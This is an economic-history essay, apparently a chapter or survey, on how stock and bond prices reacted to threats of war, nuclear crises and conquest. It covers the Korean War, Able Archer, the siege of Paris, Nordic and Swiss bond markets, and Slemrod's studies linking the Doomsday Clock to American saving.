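Stocks recovered even though many Americans feared another world war. Either shareholders were much less worried than the public, or they expected a world war that American companies would survive and perhaps profit from.

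### Trading on the memory of the last war

Ferguson's explanation is that many investors expected another big war to raise prices permanently, as the Second World War had. After the First World War, prices in Britain and the United States had risen and then fallen painfully from late 1920, but after the Second, governments made no attempt to bring them back down.

Someone who believes this wants to own things rather than be owed fixed sums of money. In the summer of 1950, investors bought shares in Rhodesian copper mines and bid up gold in the few places where they could trade it freely. Copper, rubber, tin, lead and cotton led a commodity boom. By 15 July the *Economist* thought the boom large enough to suggest that the "tepid war" had reached boiling point.

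Investors also expected the American government to ration materials, as it had in the 1940s. Rationing would hurt makers of cars and televisions, which competed with the military for metal. Limits on consumer credit and housing loans also seemed likely, as did higher taxes.

Taxes alone could account for a fall as large as the first day's. If investors value a company by discounting steady profits at 7 per cent a year, the next three years of profits make up about 18 per cent of its value. A wartime tax that took 30 per cent of those profits would lower the share price by 5.5 per cent, slightly more than the S&P index lost on 26 June. Congress did pass an excess-profits tax that winter. An investor with no fear of atomic bombs could therefore have had good reason to sell, though the example doesn't show that taxes caused the fall.

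Markets outside the United States offer the best hint that investors feared a wider war. The *Economist* noted a significant effect on securities "nearest to the storm centre", especially Japanese bonds, while prices in London were marked down only cautiously. German shares did not catch up with other markets until long after the threat of escalation had faded. Ferguson points out that a world war would have devastated Germany again, and thinks one could plausibly have begun with an American atomic attack on Chinese troops and a Soviet reprisal against Berlin. But Japanese bonds may have reacted because Japan was close to the conventional war, and German shares may have lagged because companies were still recovering from the Second World War.

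The 1940s were only a partly reliable guide to how markets would behave. Most commodities rose in price, with peak rises ranging from 14 per cent for wheat to 79 per cent for sugar. Gold, however, lost value, and copper and aluminium rose most after the war, when civilian demand surged. In Ferguson's comparison, measured in sterling, American shares easily beat the other stocks and bonds. By late 1952 it was clear that inflation depended mostly on how strict each country's fiscal and monetary policies were.

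### Why Treasury yields could not show fear

The Federal Reserve was controlling bond prices, so they can't help separate these motives. From 1942 it kept the yield on long-term Treasury bonds at or below 2.5 per cent by standing ready to buy them at the price that produced that yield. It did so to let the government borrow cheaply for the Second World War.

Suppose a 25-year bond that pays 2.5 per cent a year trades at $100, and frightened investors would accept $95 for it. In a free market its yield would rise to about 2.8 per cent. If the Federal Reserve keeps offering $100, nobody will sell for less, and the yield stays at 2.5 per cent. The Fed ends up with more bonds and the banking system with more money, but a researcher who looks only at yields will not see the selling.

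A ceiling on yields hides only fears that would push them up, such as fear of extinction or inflation. Precautionary saving could still have pushed yields down. But officials managed yields below the ceiling, so a small fall in 1950 would also have been hard to interpret. Ferguson describes American long-term rates in the period as "artificially depressed".

Inflation would have been the main reason for higher yields. Consumer prices rose by about 9 per cent in the year to February 1951, so a bond that yielded 2.4 per cent lost more than 6 per cent of its buying power. The Federal Reserve wanted to stop buying bonds because this added to inflation, while the Treasury wanted to keep borrowing cheaply. The Accord of 4 March 1951 settled the dispute by ending the Federal Reserve's commitment to hold yields down. Long-term yields then rose to about 2.7 per cent by the end of the year. Truman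 dismissed MacArthur five weeks after the Accord, so the change of policy makes it hard to find any effect of war news on bonds that spring, even with the cap gone.

### Suez, Taiwan, Berlin and the alert of 1973

The crises between Korea and Cuba had a more explicit nuclear element, but most are poorly suited to event studies. The table lists the clearest public nuclear signal or threat of war in each crisis, as well as the October 1973 alert. It also gives the first full day New York investors could trade on each one.

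| Crisis | Public signal | First full trading day | Other news affecting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | 16 March 1955: Eisenhower says the US could use small atomic weapons in a war | 17 March | Senate hearings on whether stocks were too high |
| Suez, 1956 | 5 November: the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hints at rocket attacks on Britain and France | 7 November | Ceasefire at Suez; Eisenhower's re-election |
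| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | 7 September: Khrushchev warns that an attack on China is an attack on the Soviet Union | 8 September | Recovery from a recession |
| Berlin, 1958–59 | 27 November 1958: Khrushchev gives the West six months to leave Berlin | 28 November | He had announced the demand on 10 November |
| Berlin, 1961 | 25 July: Kennedy speaks on television about Berlin and fallout shelters | 26 July | He also asks for over $3 billion in extra defence spending |
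| Middle East, 1973 | 25 October: US forces go on worldwide alert | 26 October | Arab oil embargo; Watergate |

Timing makes the market's reaction to the Suez crisis hard to measure. The New York Stock Exchange closed on 6 November for the presidential election, and by the time it reopened, Britain and France had agreed to stop fighting and Americans had re-elected their president. The return on the day it reopened combines the effects of the Soviet threat, the ceasefire and the election, and nobody can say how much each contributed. In 1961 the problem is different, because the speech that raised the prospect of war also promised large orders to defence companies.

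Researchers have rarely studied these dates individually. Finer notes that little work exists on the financial effects of nuclear risk, and that finance researchers have mostly included nuclear crises in much broader samples. His own list of crises omits Indochina in 1954, when American officials considered using nuclear weapons but made no public threat, so investors could only have guessed at the danger. He notes that one usable poll coincided with the Taiwan crisis of 1954–55 and recorded the highest expectation of war in his series. People were clearly frightened, but nobody has matched their fear to daily price changes.

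Quantpedia's *Factor Performance in Cold War Crises* follows American stocks for three months before and after the start of five crises: the Berlin Blockade of 1948, Korea, Suez, Berlin in 1961 and Cuba. Stocks seemed to continue performing well after the initial phase of a crisis, and they were most volatile around the Cuban crisis. Five episodes are too few to support a general rule, and three months leaves time for much other news to affect prices. All five crises also ended without a nuclear war, so one would expect prices to recover.

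Quantpedia found no good daily series of government bond prices for the 1940s and 1950s, when most buyers held their bonds to maturity. It instead compared shares in utilities, such as power companies, with the average of nine other industries, because utility shares respond strongly to interest rates. Utilities did worse, and Quantpedia concludes that bond-like assets were probably a poor hedge. This is weak evidence about bonds, since utilities may have lagged because regulators set their prices, while other companies could charge more or sell to the military. Energy shares tended to do well, which fits Ferguson's account of investors who associated war with inflation.

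Ferguson thinks markets became steadily less sensitive to international crises as the superpowers kept settling them. The failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in April 1961 had a minimal effect on markets. Investors treated the Middle Eastern conflicts of the 1970s mainly as an inflation risk. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Wall Street was paying more attention to Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Henry Kaufman, then chief bond analyst at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, told Ferguson that Volcker's tighter policy had raised bond yields far more than the invasion had.

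Investors may have been right to relax, because each peaceful settlement was some evidence that leaders could control a crisis, though not strong evidence, since a short run of peaceful endings could also be luck. Ferguson draws a parallel with the decades before 1914, when a series of diplomatic crises also ended without a general war. He argues that markets are calm when there has been no major war recently, and that their calm is a poor guide to whether one is coming. His argument is a persuasive warning against complacency, but it doesn't show that investors were wrong about any particular crisis after 1962.

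### Able Archer and a danger few people knew about

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO staff practised the procedures for ordering nuclear strikes. The 1983 exercise, which ended on 11 November, included a new message format and periods of radio silence. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in West Germany.

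During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, with nuclear weapons ready. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. If he had advised raising it, each side might have mistaken the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

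The public knew nothing of this. The story emerged gradually from the late 1980s, mainly through Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had been spying for Britain. The American government's most alarming review of the episode, written in 1990, stayed secret until 2015.

Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Nate Jones, who led the effort to have it released, thinks the danger was real. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 had concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, who used archives from the former Eastern Bloc, argues that Soviet and allied intelligence understood that Able Archer was an exercise. Sergei Akhromeyev, then second in command of the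 Soviet General Staff, later said that he did not remember the exercise, though he remembered worrying about NATO's autumn manoeuvres in general. The aircraft alert is good evidence that some commanders took precautions, but much weaker evidence that the leadership expected an attack.

Markets were calm during the Able Archer exercise in November 1983. The S&P index rose by about 2 per cent in the week that the exercise ended. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds averaged about 11.7 per cent that month, compared with 11.5 per cent in October, a small change for the period.

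That calm does not show that investors overlooked nuclear danger. There was little extra danger to price if Miles is right, and if the 1990 review is right, the danger was serious but investors could not have known about it. They did know about the airliner and the new missiles, and on 20 November some 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Prices that autumn are therefore modest evidence that investors did not think the general risk of war was rising fast.

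### The lithium shares that revealed a secret

Armen Alchian used stock prices to identify lithium as the fuel in the hydrogen bomb, which seems to suggest that markets can price even well-kept secrets. His study is a good example of when they can, but the secret Soviet alarm of 1983 differed from the lithium case in almost every way that matters to a trader.

Newhard reports that shares in Lithium Corporation of America touched a low of $3.50 in mid-September 1953, ended that year at $5.125 and reached $8.875 on 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the first American test with lithium fuel. Alchian recalled a steeper rise, from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. The price did not pass $13 until 23 March, three weeks after the test. By then newspapers had reported an enormous hydrogen explosion, although they had not named the fuel.

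The three companies that Newhard uses to represent the rival metals (beryllium, thallium and thorium) gained between 61 and 64 per cent in 1954, while the lithium company gained 461 per cent and the Dow 43 per cent. Alchian had to choose lithium much earlier, with less evidence than these full-year figures provide.

Struby tested what Alchian could have seen by the end of 1953. He added up the company's abnormal returns from August and found that the total became statistically significant in mid-November, shortly before a 30 November report that the company's revenue per share for the first three quarters was eight times higher than a year earlier. Traders who knew those results early might have driven up the price without knowing anything about bombs.

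The result also depends on what counts as a normal return. In early 1953 the company's shares moved by about 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent move in the Dow, but after the tests they moved by about 1.4 per cent. When Struby uses data from both periods to estimate the expected return, the abnormal returns are mostly insignificant until the end of March 1954. Alchian was right about lithium, but the share price in 1953 was weaker evidence for it than the story suggests.

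Lithium was not a complete secret either. In 1952 the magazine *Popular Science* had speculated that it might become "the H Bomb metal". Alchian already had a short list of candidates and needed share prices only to choose between them. A trader without that list who saw the lithium shares rise could have thought of many other explanations.

The information could affect the share price because one company stood to gain from it. Weapons makers had to buy the metal, and an investor who guessed right would have profited within months. Lithium Corporation's sales doubled in 1955 and again in 1956, so the higher share price was justified. In November 1983 there was no comparable company to invest in. The people who knew about the Soviet alert were mostly officers and intelligence officials on both sides, and they could have profited from betting on a fall in stocks only if other investors became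 frightened while markets were still working.

### Studies that pool many crises

A market move after a single event may be a coincidence, so some researchers study many events together. Among the 49 news events that Cutler and colleagues studied, the largest market reactions did not follow the greatest threats to life. Stocks fell 6.62 per cent on the first trading day after Eisenhower's heart attack in September 1955, more than after the invasion of South Korea and about two and a half times as much as after Kennedy's speech on Cuba. They fell 4.37 per cent after Pearl Harbor. They rose 3.98 per cent after Kennedy's assassination, when power passed smoothly to Lyndon Johnson.

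A president's heart attack can move prices more than a nuclear scare if it changes the odds more. Eisenhower's heart attack made a new president with different policies much more likely, whereas a nuclear scare may raise the chance of war by only a few percentage points.

The Economist's *Investors ignore world-changing events such as war, missile crisis, nuclear meltdown* uses the same study to defend investors who ignore alarming headlines. It reports that the standard deviation of returns on days of big news was less than three times that of an ordinary day. Even at three times, each news day would contribute only nine times as much to the variance of returns (the square of the standard deviation) as an ordinary day. The 49 events would therefore account for less than 4 per cent of the total variance over the roughly 12,000 trading days between 1941 and 1987. Unexpected changes in dividends,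 industrial production, interest rates and other economic measures explained more, but still only about a fifth of the monthly variation in stock returns from 1926 to 1985.

An investor who holds shares for decades can therefore reasonably ignore most political news. *The Economist* goes further and concludes that the news that matters usually comes from the economy or the financial system rather than from battlefields. That conclusion doesn't extend to nuclear war, because the sample contains no day on which one began. The average covers only events that turned out to be survivable, so it cannot measure the damage an unsurvivable one would do.

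Berkman, Jacobsen and Lee (2011), in *Time-varying rare disaster risk and stock returns*, find a much larger role for political danger. They built an index from 447 international political crises between 1918 and 2006, about five a year, as a proxy for how likely investors thought a disaster was. Changes in the index had a large effect on the average return and volatility of the world stock market. Stocks also tended to be cheap relative to company earnings and dividends when crisis risk was high.

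The link between crises and cheap stocks helps to choose between theories. In Barro's basic model, a greater risk of a survivable disaster raises share prices relative to earnings. Berkman and colleagues find the opposite, which better fits later models such as Gabaix's and Wachter's. But the number of crises is only an indirect measure of fear, and crises cluster in troubled periods such as the 1930s, when investors had other reasons to pay little for shares.

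The results of Berkman and colleagues also differ from those of Cutler and colleagues partly because the two studies measured different things. Cutler and colleagues looked at how American stocks moved on individual days, most of them with news about American politics or policy. Berkman and colleagues tracked how the level of international danger changed over time and how it affected stocks worldwide, including in countries much closer to the fighting. A long run of crises can have a large effect on stocks even if the reactions to individual headlines are small, especially if tension builds too slowly to make any one day stand out.

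Neither study isolates nuclear danger. The seven crises on Finer's list would make up less than 2 per cent of the sample of 447 even if it included them all, so the results mostly describe how investors respond to the threat of conventional war. Finer suggests measuring Cold War tension over several decades and testing whether it affected the returns that investors demanded on different stocks. Such a study could use the slow rises in tension over Berlin and Taiwan, which are almost useless to a researcher who has to choose a single day.

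## Bond and stock prices of countries facing conquest

No Cold War crisis ended in nuclear war, so nobody can check the odds investors gave it. But several European countries whose bonds and shares traded in the late 1930s lost their independence soon afterwards, while others that seemed just as exposed kept it. One outcome can't prove a probability wrong, since a country with a 20 per cent chance of being conquered will sometimes be conquered. Researchers can still check whether prices moved before the invasions, whether they fell furthest in the countries Germany went on to conquer, and whether people who bought at the lowest prices got their money back.

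### Calm until the last week of July 1914

Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. By 4 August all the great powers of Europe except Italy were at war. The table gives their bond yields, which Ferguson took from the *Economist*.

| Government bond yield (%) | 26 June | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
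| France | 3.59 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austria | 4.71 | 5.00 | 5.13 |

Nearly four weeks after the assassination, only Austrian yields had risen much. The earliest English-language report of possible financial consequences that Ferguson could find appeared on page 19 of *The Times* on 22 July.

Even the jump in yields in the last week is a poor measure of who investors thought would lose. British yields rose the most, by 22 basis points, although Britain was the least likely to be overrun. The more likely cause is a rush to raise cash. Foreign debtors stopped sending money to London, banks called in their loans, and dealers who had bought shares with borrowed money had to sell whatever they could.

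The Vienna stock exchange closed on 27 July 1914, the rest of continental Europe's exchanges by 30 July, and London's and New York's on 31 July. London stayed shut until 4 January 1915, and New York kept some restrictions until April. Ferguson thinks that prices would otherwise have collapsed as badly as in 1929, or worse. For the months when the exchanges were closed, he has only scattered prices from street trading. By the end of 1914 Russian government bonds had lost 8.8 per cent, British ones 9.3 per cent, French ones 13.2 per cent and Austrian ones 23 per cent. Russian bonds had fallen least, but they were the worst of the four to hold from then on. The Bolsheviks defaulted in February 1918, and by the 1930s the bonds were almost worthless.

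Ferguson concludes that a general war was unlikely in early 1914, because well-informed investors would have seen it coming. He uses this to argue against historians who describe a steady slide towards war. His argument is strong as an account of what the public could know, but much of the danger that July was secret, so prices can't be expected to have reflected it. Germany privately promised in early July to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and the Austrians concealed the harsh terms of their ultimatum until they delivered it on 23 July.

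### Earlier warnings in the 1930s

Investors who remembered 1914 reacted sooner to the approach of the Second World War. In London, German bonds began to fall almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds in 1935. Shares in the arms maker Vickers rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. From February 1938 the pound slipped against the dollar, and the Bank of England's reserves shrank. Ferguson suggests that investors priced in the war at least a year before it began, and perhaps three. The earliest dates are doubtful because many governments were defaulting or blocking payments abroad, so fear of default alone could have hurt German bonds. The flight from the pound in 1938 is better evidence that investors feared war.

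Foreseeing the war did not help investors predict its effect on prices. Between September 1939 and May 1945 British shares rose 63 per cent, while the Dow rose 6 per cent in sterling terms, even though German bombers could reach London but not New York. An investor guided by the experience of 1914 would have bought American shares.

### Shares fell further in the countries that survived

Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, compared Poland and France, which Germany conquered, with Sweden and Britain, which stayed independent. They used month-end prices and adjusted them for changes in the exchange rate with the dollar, assuming that a worried owner could have bought dollars instead.

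| Country | Period | Stocks | Government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | February to August 1939 | −23.2% | −11.8% (local currency), −21.3% (dollar bonds) |
| France | Outbreak of war, 1939 | −26% | −11.5% |
| France | End of April to end of May 1940 | −22.4% | −5.6% |
| Sweden | February 1938 to April 1940 | −36.3% | −46% |
| Britain | February 1938 to July 1940 | −55.1% | −50.1% (to May 1940) |

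Polish investors reacted before the invasion. Share prices peaked in February 1939, about two weeks before Germany occupied what was left of the Czech lands, and then fell until trading ended. Prices were a more sober guide than the country's most popular newspaper, which announced the "overwhelming military superiority" of Poland's side on 19 August. Propaganda may have shaped the headlines.

Burdekin and Siklos cite a loss of less than 25 per cent for France, which understates the decline because it matches only the last month of trading. Shares had already dropped 26 per cent when war broke out, though they partly recovered during the quiet winter that followed.

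Shares in Britain and Sweden, which were not conquered, did worse than shares in Poland and France, but the price records end at different points in the war. The Polish record stops the day before the invasion, and the French one at the end of May 1940, two weeks before German troops entered Paris. British and Swedish investors kept trading through the spring and summer of 1940, when they had seen what the German army could do. If the Warsaw and Paris exchanges had stayed open for another month, Polish and French losses would probably have been much larger.

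British shares reached their low at the end of July 1940, when the Battle of Britain had barely begun, and had gained 25.7 per cent by the end of October, so investors seem to have anticipated Britain's survival. Białkowski and Ronn see the same turning point in British bonds, which recovered to 80 per cent of their February 1938 value by August 1940 and then stayed there. This is much weaker evidence, because the values are in dollars. The pound was worth about $5 in early 1938, and the British government fixed it at about $4.03 after war broke out, so a bond whose price in pounds had not changed would also have ended up at 80 per cent.

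### Finding turning points without a list of dates

Some bonds kept trading after the governments that issued them fell. *History as Reflected in Capital Markets* (Frey and Kucher, 2000) tracked German, Austrian, French, Belgian and Swiss bonds traded in neutral Switzerland from 1933 to 1948. The Swiss authorities neither controlled bond prices nor kept foreign buyers out. All the bonds paid in Swiss francs, so inflation at home could not reduce the value of the repayments.

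Frey and Kucher searched for structural breaks, as Burdekin and Siklos did for 1962, because a researcher who picks the dates for an event study might test only the famous days. Their breaks were dates at which the typical level of a series changed. For example, if a bond yields 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9 per cent in six successive months, a single average of 4.5 fits badly, and the squared errors add up to 1.54. If the average may change once, the total drops to 0.93 with a change after the second month and to 0.04 with a change after the third. A computer tries every possible date and keeps the one with the smallest total.

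Allowing a change always improves the fit, even in random data, so the improvement has to be larger than luck would produce. Frey and Kucher found out how large by simulating 5,000 price series that contained no breaks. They also had to deal with the fact that bond prices wander, which can look like a jump. Their equation is

log price = constant + β₁ × last month's log price + β₂ × last month's log market index + γ × D + noise

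D is 0 before the date being tested and 1 from that date on, and γ measures the break. The search used windows of about three years, because over the whole period a later rise could cancel a fall and hide both breaks.

The test produces only dates. A person still has to decide which event goes with each date, and hindsight can return at that stage.

### What moved bonds in Switzerland

The table gives the main breaks, in per cent. A dash means that the test found none.

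| Event | Germany | Austria | Belgium | France | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany annexes Austria, March 1938 | – | −46 | – | – | – |
| Germany occupies the Czech lands, March 1939 | −17 | – | – | – | – |
| War breaks out, September 1939 | −39 | −46 | −10 | −25 | +3 |
| Germany invades the Low Countries and France, May 1940 | +8 | – | −35 | −31 | +4 |
| Germany invades the Soviet Union, June 1941 | – | – | – | – | +4 |
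| Soviet counter-offensive at Stalingrad, November 1942 | −7 | – | – | – | – |
| Allies land in Normandy, June 1944 | – | – | +6 | +16 | – |
| Yalta conference, February 1945 | −34 | – | – | – | – |
| Germany surrenders, May 1945 | – | – | +7 | – | – |

Frey and Kucher read γ as a percentage, but it is a difference in logarithms, so −39 is a fall of about 32 per cent. The Belgian and French figures for May 1940 are simple differences between prices before and after a gap in trading that lasted until the following February, by which time investors also knew that Britain had held out.

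The outbreak of war is the only event that moved all five countries' bonds. It hurt German bonds even more than French ones, so investors were not simply betting on which side would win. They seem to have thought that a long war would leave any government less able to pay foreigners. German bonds regained their pre-war level after the victories of 1940 but fell steadily from the second half of 1941, as investors correctly lost confidence in Germany while its armies were still advancing on Moscow.

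Some famous events had no visible effect on prices. German bonds did not react to the surrender in May 1945, presumably because everyone expected it by then. The Munich agreement of September 1938 produced no break in any series, though this may be because the data are monthly and the panic and the relief both came within a few weeks.

Several of the matches between breaks and events are unconvincing. Frey and Kucher (2000), in *World War II as reflected on capital markets*, attribute a 4 per cent fall in French bonds to Germany's occupation of the Rhineland, but that happened in March 1936 and the break is in May, when a left-wing coalition won the French election. They link a 7 per cent rise in Swiss bonds in September 1936 to goodwill from the Berlin Olympics, although Switzerland devalued its currency that month. The fall in German bonds in February 1945, which they put at 37 per cent,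 may partly reflect Switzerland's decision that month to freeze German assets. They also found no event to match one break in Belgian bonds and one in French bonds. This objection does not apply to the large breaks of 1938 to 1940, because they are far bigger than the others and occur in the months when one would expect them.

Investors who bought at the lowest prices made large gains. Belgian bonds sank to about 30 per cent of their face value in 1940 and were back at full value by 1946. German bonds fell as low as 15 per cent before the currency reform of 1948. West Germany resumed full payments in 1954, and its bonds stood at 99.8 per cent at the end of 1955. All four foreign governments eventually acknowledged their debts and resumed payments, though none paid the interest they had missed during the war. French bonds never fell below 20 per cent of face value, even after France stopped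 paying in November 1942, so some investors must have expected a French state to return and honour its debts.

### Nordic investors and the wars of 1939 and 1940

The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, and Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940. Nordic historians have mostly written that few people there expected these attacks. Waldenström and Frey (2006), in *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments*, checked the work of nineteen of those historians against government bond yields in the four Nordic capitals. They used a break test much like the six-month example above. Each pair of figures in the table gives the change in yield in basis points, first in the country's own market and then in Stockholm.

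| Event | Denmark | Finland | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi-Soviet pact and outbreak of war, August to September 1939 | +122 / +136 | +62 / +864 | +38 / +201 |
| Soviet attack on Finland | none / +215 | closed / +2,083 | +48 / +176 |
| Peace in Finland, March 1940 | none / none | closed / −1,298 | −55 / none |
| German invasion, April 1940 | closed / +361 | none | closed / +333 |

Bond yields rose months before each attack, which contradicts accounts that populations felt safe. Finland is the clearest case. Investors in Stockholm pushed Finnish yields up by more than 8 percentage points in September 1939, when one historian still found "no sense of immediate danger" in the country. The Finnish government began sending some troops home in mid-November, two weeks before the Soviet attack.

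Waldenström and Frey also estimate the odds of war. They divide the yield just before each invasion by the peak just after it, and get about 35 per cent for Finland, 40 per cent for Denmark and 54 per cent for Norway. These figures are too high, because the ratio can't reach zero. Danish bonds yielded 7.5 per cent before the invasion and 19 per cent at the peak. If investors had thought war impossible and the yield had been an ordinary 3.5 per cent, the same method would still have given odds of 18 per cent. It is better to measure both yields from the peacetime level:

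(7.5 − 3.5) ÷ (19 − 3.5) = 26 per cent

The same correction gives about 26 per cent for Finland and 37 per cent for Norway. These estimates are rough, because a peak in the first days of a war partly reflects panic, but investors who put the odds at one in four were far from feeling safe. Such odds are also compatible with the historians' claim that the invasions came as a surprise.

The evidence for Denmark and Norway is weaker than for Finland. War in Europe raised yields almost everywhere, and in Copenhagen Danish yields rose less than Swedish ones, so Danish investors may not have been pricing in a threat to Denmark in particular. In Oslo, yields fell by 55 basis points when Finland made peace in mid-March 1940, only four weeks before the Germans landed in Norway.

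Investors in Stockholm reacted more strongly than investors in the threatened countries to almost every event. Waldenström has argued elsewhere that governments treat foreign bondholders worse than their own citizens, so foreigners had more to fear. Investors may also have been more hopeful about their own country. The Nordic data can't separate these explanations, because the bonds traded in Stockholm were different loans, in a different currency, from those traded at home.

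### One bond with two prices in the siege of Paris

The Franco-Prussian War comes close to the ideal test. In September 1870 the Prussian army surrounded Paris and cut the telegraph lines. The exchanges in Paris, Lyon and Bordeaux stayed open and kept trading the same French government bond, the 3 per cent rente. Jha, Koudijs and Salgado (2024) collected the bond's daily prices for *Markets under Siege*.

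In peacetime, the rente, France's government bond, sold for practically the same price everywhere. During the 131-day siege of Paris, its price averaged 0.93 per cent higher in the city than outside. Most of that gap opened after 9 November 1870, when newly drafted French citizens defeated Prussian regulars at Coulmiers, near Orléans. From then until the ceasefire of 28 January 1871, the price was 1.80 per cent higher in Paris. During the peace negotiations it was 2.59 per cent lower there, and the prices converged again only when the treaty became public.

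Patriotism might explain why Parisians paid more during the fighting, but it can't easily explain why they paid less after the ceasefire. Jha and colleagues propose a difference in political belief. The republican leaders in Paris thought that victories would win France better peace terms, while much of the provinces thought that more fighting was pointless. In their model,

value of the peace terms = α^(victories − defeats)

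where α is how much an investor thinks that battles matter. Take α = 1.10 for Paris and 1.05 for the provinces. While the war continues, Parisians place more value on the chance of future victories. Once it stops with, say, five more defeats than victories, the terms are worth 1.10⁻⁵ = 0.62 to a Parisian and 1.05⁻⁵ = 0.78 to someone in Lyon. The belief that had made Parisians more optimistic now makes them more pessimistic.

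Most of the model's other predictions also hold. News of major battles moved prices in Paris by about 1.2 percentage points more than prices elsewhere. The ceasefire raised prices in Lyon and Bordeaux by almost 5 per cent and lowered them slightly in Paris. The treaty then took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France and made it pay a quarter of its yearly output. Prices outside Paris fell by about 4 per cent, but the Paris price hardly moved because investors there had judged the terms more accurately this time.

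Differences in information do not seem to explain the gap between prices inside and outside Paris. News travelled by balloon and carrier pigeon, and newspapers in Bordeaux printed the Paris price, but the prices did not converge when news arrived. The gap was widest during the negotiations, when communication had become easier. A shortage of cash in the besieged city doesn't explain it either, since four other securities that traded both inside and outside Paris showed no such pattern. Traders could not easily close the gap. Jha and colleagues searched almost 30,000 pigeon messages and found at most 22 that might have been instructions to profit from it.

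This is strong evidence that local opinion can affect the price of even a very widely traded bond. It also suggests that the effect is limited, because the disagreement amounted to only 1 to 3 per cent of the price even during a siege, when arbitrage was almost impossible.

### How far the comparison with nuclear war goes

These cases suggest that investors often notice a public threat to a country's survival, sometimes months ahead. It is hard to extend this finding to nuclear war, mainly because after a conquest there is usually still a debtor who can pay and investors who are alive to collect. Belgium stopped paying its bondholders in 1940 and resumed after the war. A trader in Zurich who bought Belgian bonds in 1941 was fairly likely to live to profit from them, whereas a New York trader who foresaw a nuclear attack in 1962 could not be as confident of surviving to profit from being right.

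Investors in threatened countries could also leave or send their money abroad. Białkowski and Ronn assume that Europeans could buy dollars, at some cost, and treat the dollar as the safe asset. They suggest that American stocks fell so little during the Cuban crisis partly because investors had no comparable refuge. This is plausible if the war would have destroyed the main financial centres. In Barro's model, a danger to one country also lowers its share prices more reliably than a danger to the whole world does, so the large falls in Warsaw and Paris don't imply that New York should have fallen as far.

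The wartime record is also least complete where it would be most useful. Helsinki stopped trading bonds seven weeks before the Soviet attack. The Swiss exchange shut from 10 May to 8 July 1940, while France was falling, and Paris did not reopen until March 1941. Elsewhere governments held yields down or controlled who could sell. Researchers studying long-run returns have to decide how to treat these gaps. Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann, in a well-known study of world stock markets, spread the loss evenly over a temporary closure and assumed a 75 per cent loss when a market disappeared for good. Białkowski and Ronn think this greatly understates the losses, because money has no dependable value under a regime that can take anyone's property, freedom or life. They count the whole investment as lost. That is accurate for the many owners whom the Nazis robbed or murdered, but it overstates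 the losses of French shareholders who could sell in 1941. Białkowski and Ronn accept that their estimate is an upper limit.

Poland is the closest of these cases to a total loss. If shareholders expected conquest to leave them with nothing, a 23.2 per cent fall in share prices implies that the risk-neutral probability of conquest rose by about 23 percentage points between February and August 1939. If they expected to keep half, it rose by about 46 points. Both figures are plausible, since Poland had powerful allies but a much stronger enemy next door. There are no later prices to test which is closer, because the Warsaw exchange did not reopen until 1991.

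## Fear of war and household saving

Prices in Warsaw, Paris and New York show what investors did with wealth they already had. The theory that fear of extinction raises interest rates depends instead on frightened households saving less of their income than calm ones.

### The Doomsday Clock and American saving

In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), the economist Joel Slemrod compared American saving from 1948 to 1979 with the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock face in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The magazine's editorial board moves the hands towards midnight when it thinks nuclear war has become more likely. In those years the clock's setting ranged from two minutes to midnight, after both superpowers had developed the hydrogen bomb, to twelve minutes, for much of the 1960s and again in the early 1970s.

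Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, measured saving by households and companies together, which averaged 10.2 per cent of their income. After controlling for income, wealth and unemployment, he found that a move of the Doomsday Clock from twelve minutes to midnight to two was associated with a saving rate about 1.7 percentage points lower. This is a large effect, since the standard deviation of the saving rate was only 1.1 points. The result held in most versions that also controlled for the age of the population, taxes on capital and defence spending. Slemrod also tried an index of press coverage of nuclear war and again found a large effect, but he did not consider the evidence conclusive.

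He also checked whether people could plausibly respond this much. He imagined someone who lives for two periods of about thirty years each and might die in a nuclear war between them. If the perceived chance of such a war had varied by 5 to 20 percentage points since 1947, the saving rate should have varied by 0.4 to 6.2 points, depending on how readily people shift their spending over time. His estimate of 1.7 points falls within this range, but the range is wide enough to fit many other estimates too.

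The Clock is the weakest part of the study. It changed only eight times in 32 years, so the data contain far fewer independent tests than years. It also records the judgement of a magazine's editors, which could differ sharply from public opinion. Between August 1959 and September 1961, the editors moved the hands back from two minutes to midnight to seven minutes, while the share of Americans who told Gallup they expected a world war rose from 19 to 53 per cent. The Clock then stayed at seven minutes throughout 1962, so the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis counts as much safer than 1957 in Slemrod's equation.

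The Clock also implies that the 1970s were safer than the 1950s, yet Americans saved no more. Slemrod suggests that larger arsenals had made a war more deadly, so he built a second measure:

threat = (17 − minutes to midnight) × number of Soviet missiles and long-range bombers

This fits the saving data better. But the Soviet arsenal grew enormously over the period, so the measure has a strong upward trend. It could therefore pick up the effect of anything else that changed steadily after the war. It also implies that moving the hands from nine minutes to four in 1979 would have cut saving by 3.9 points, more than a third of its average level.

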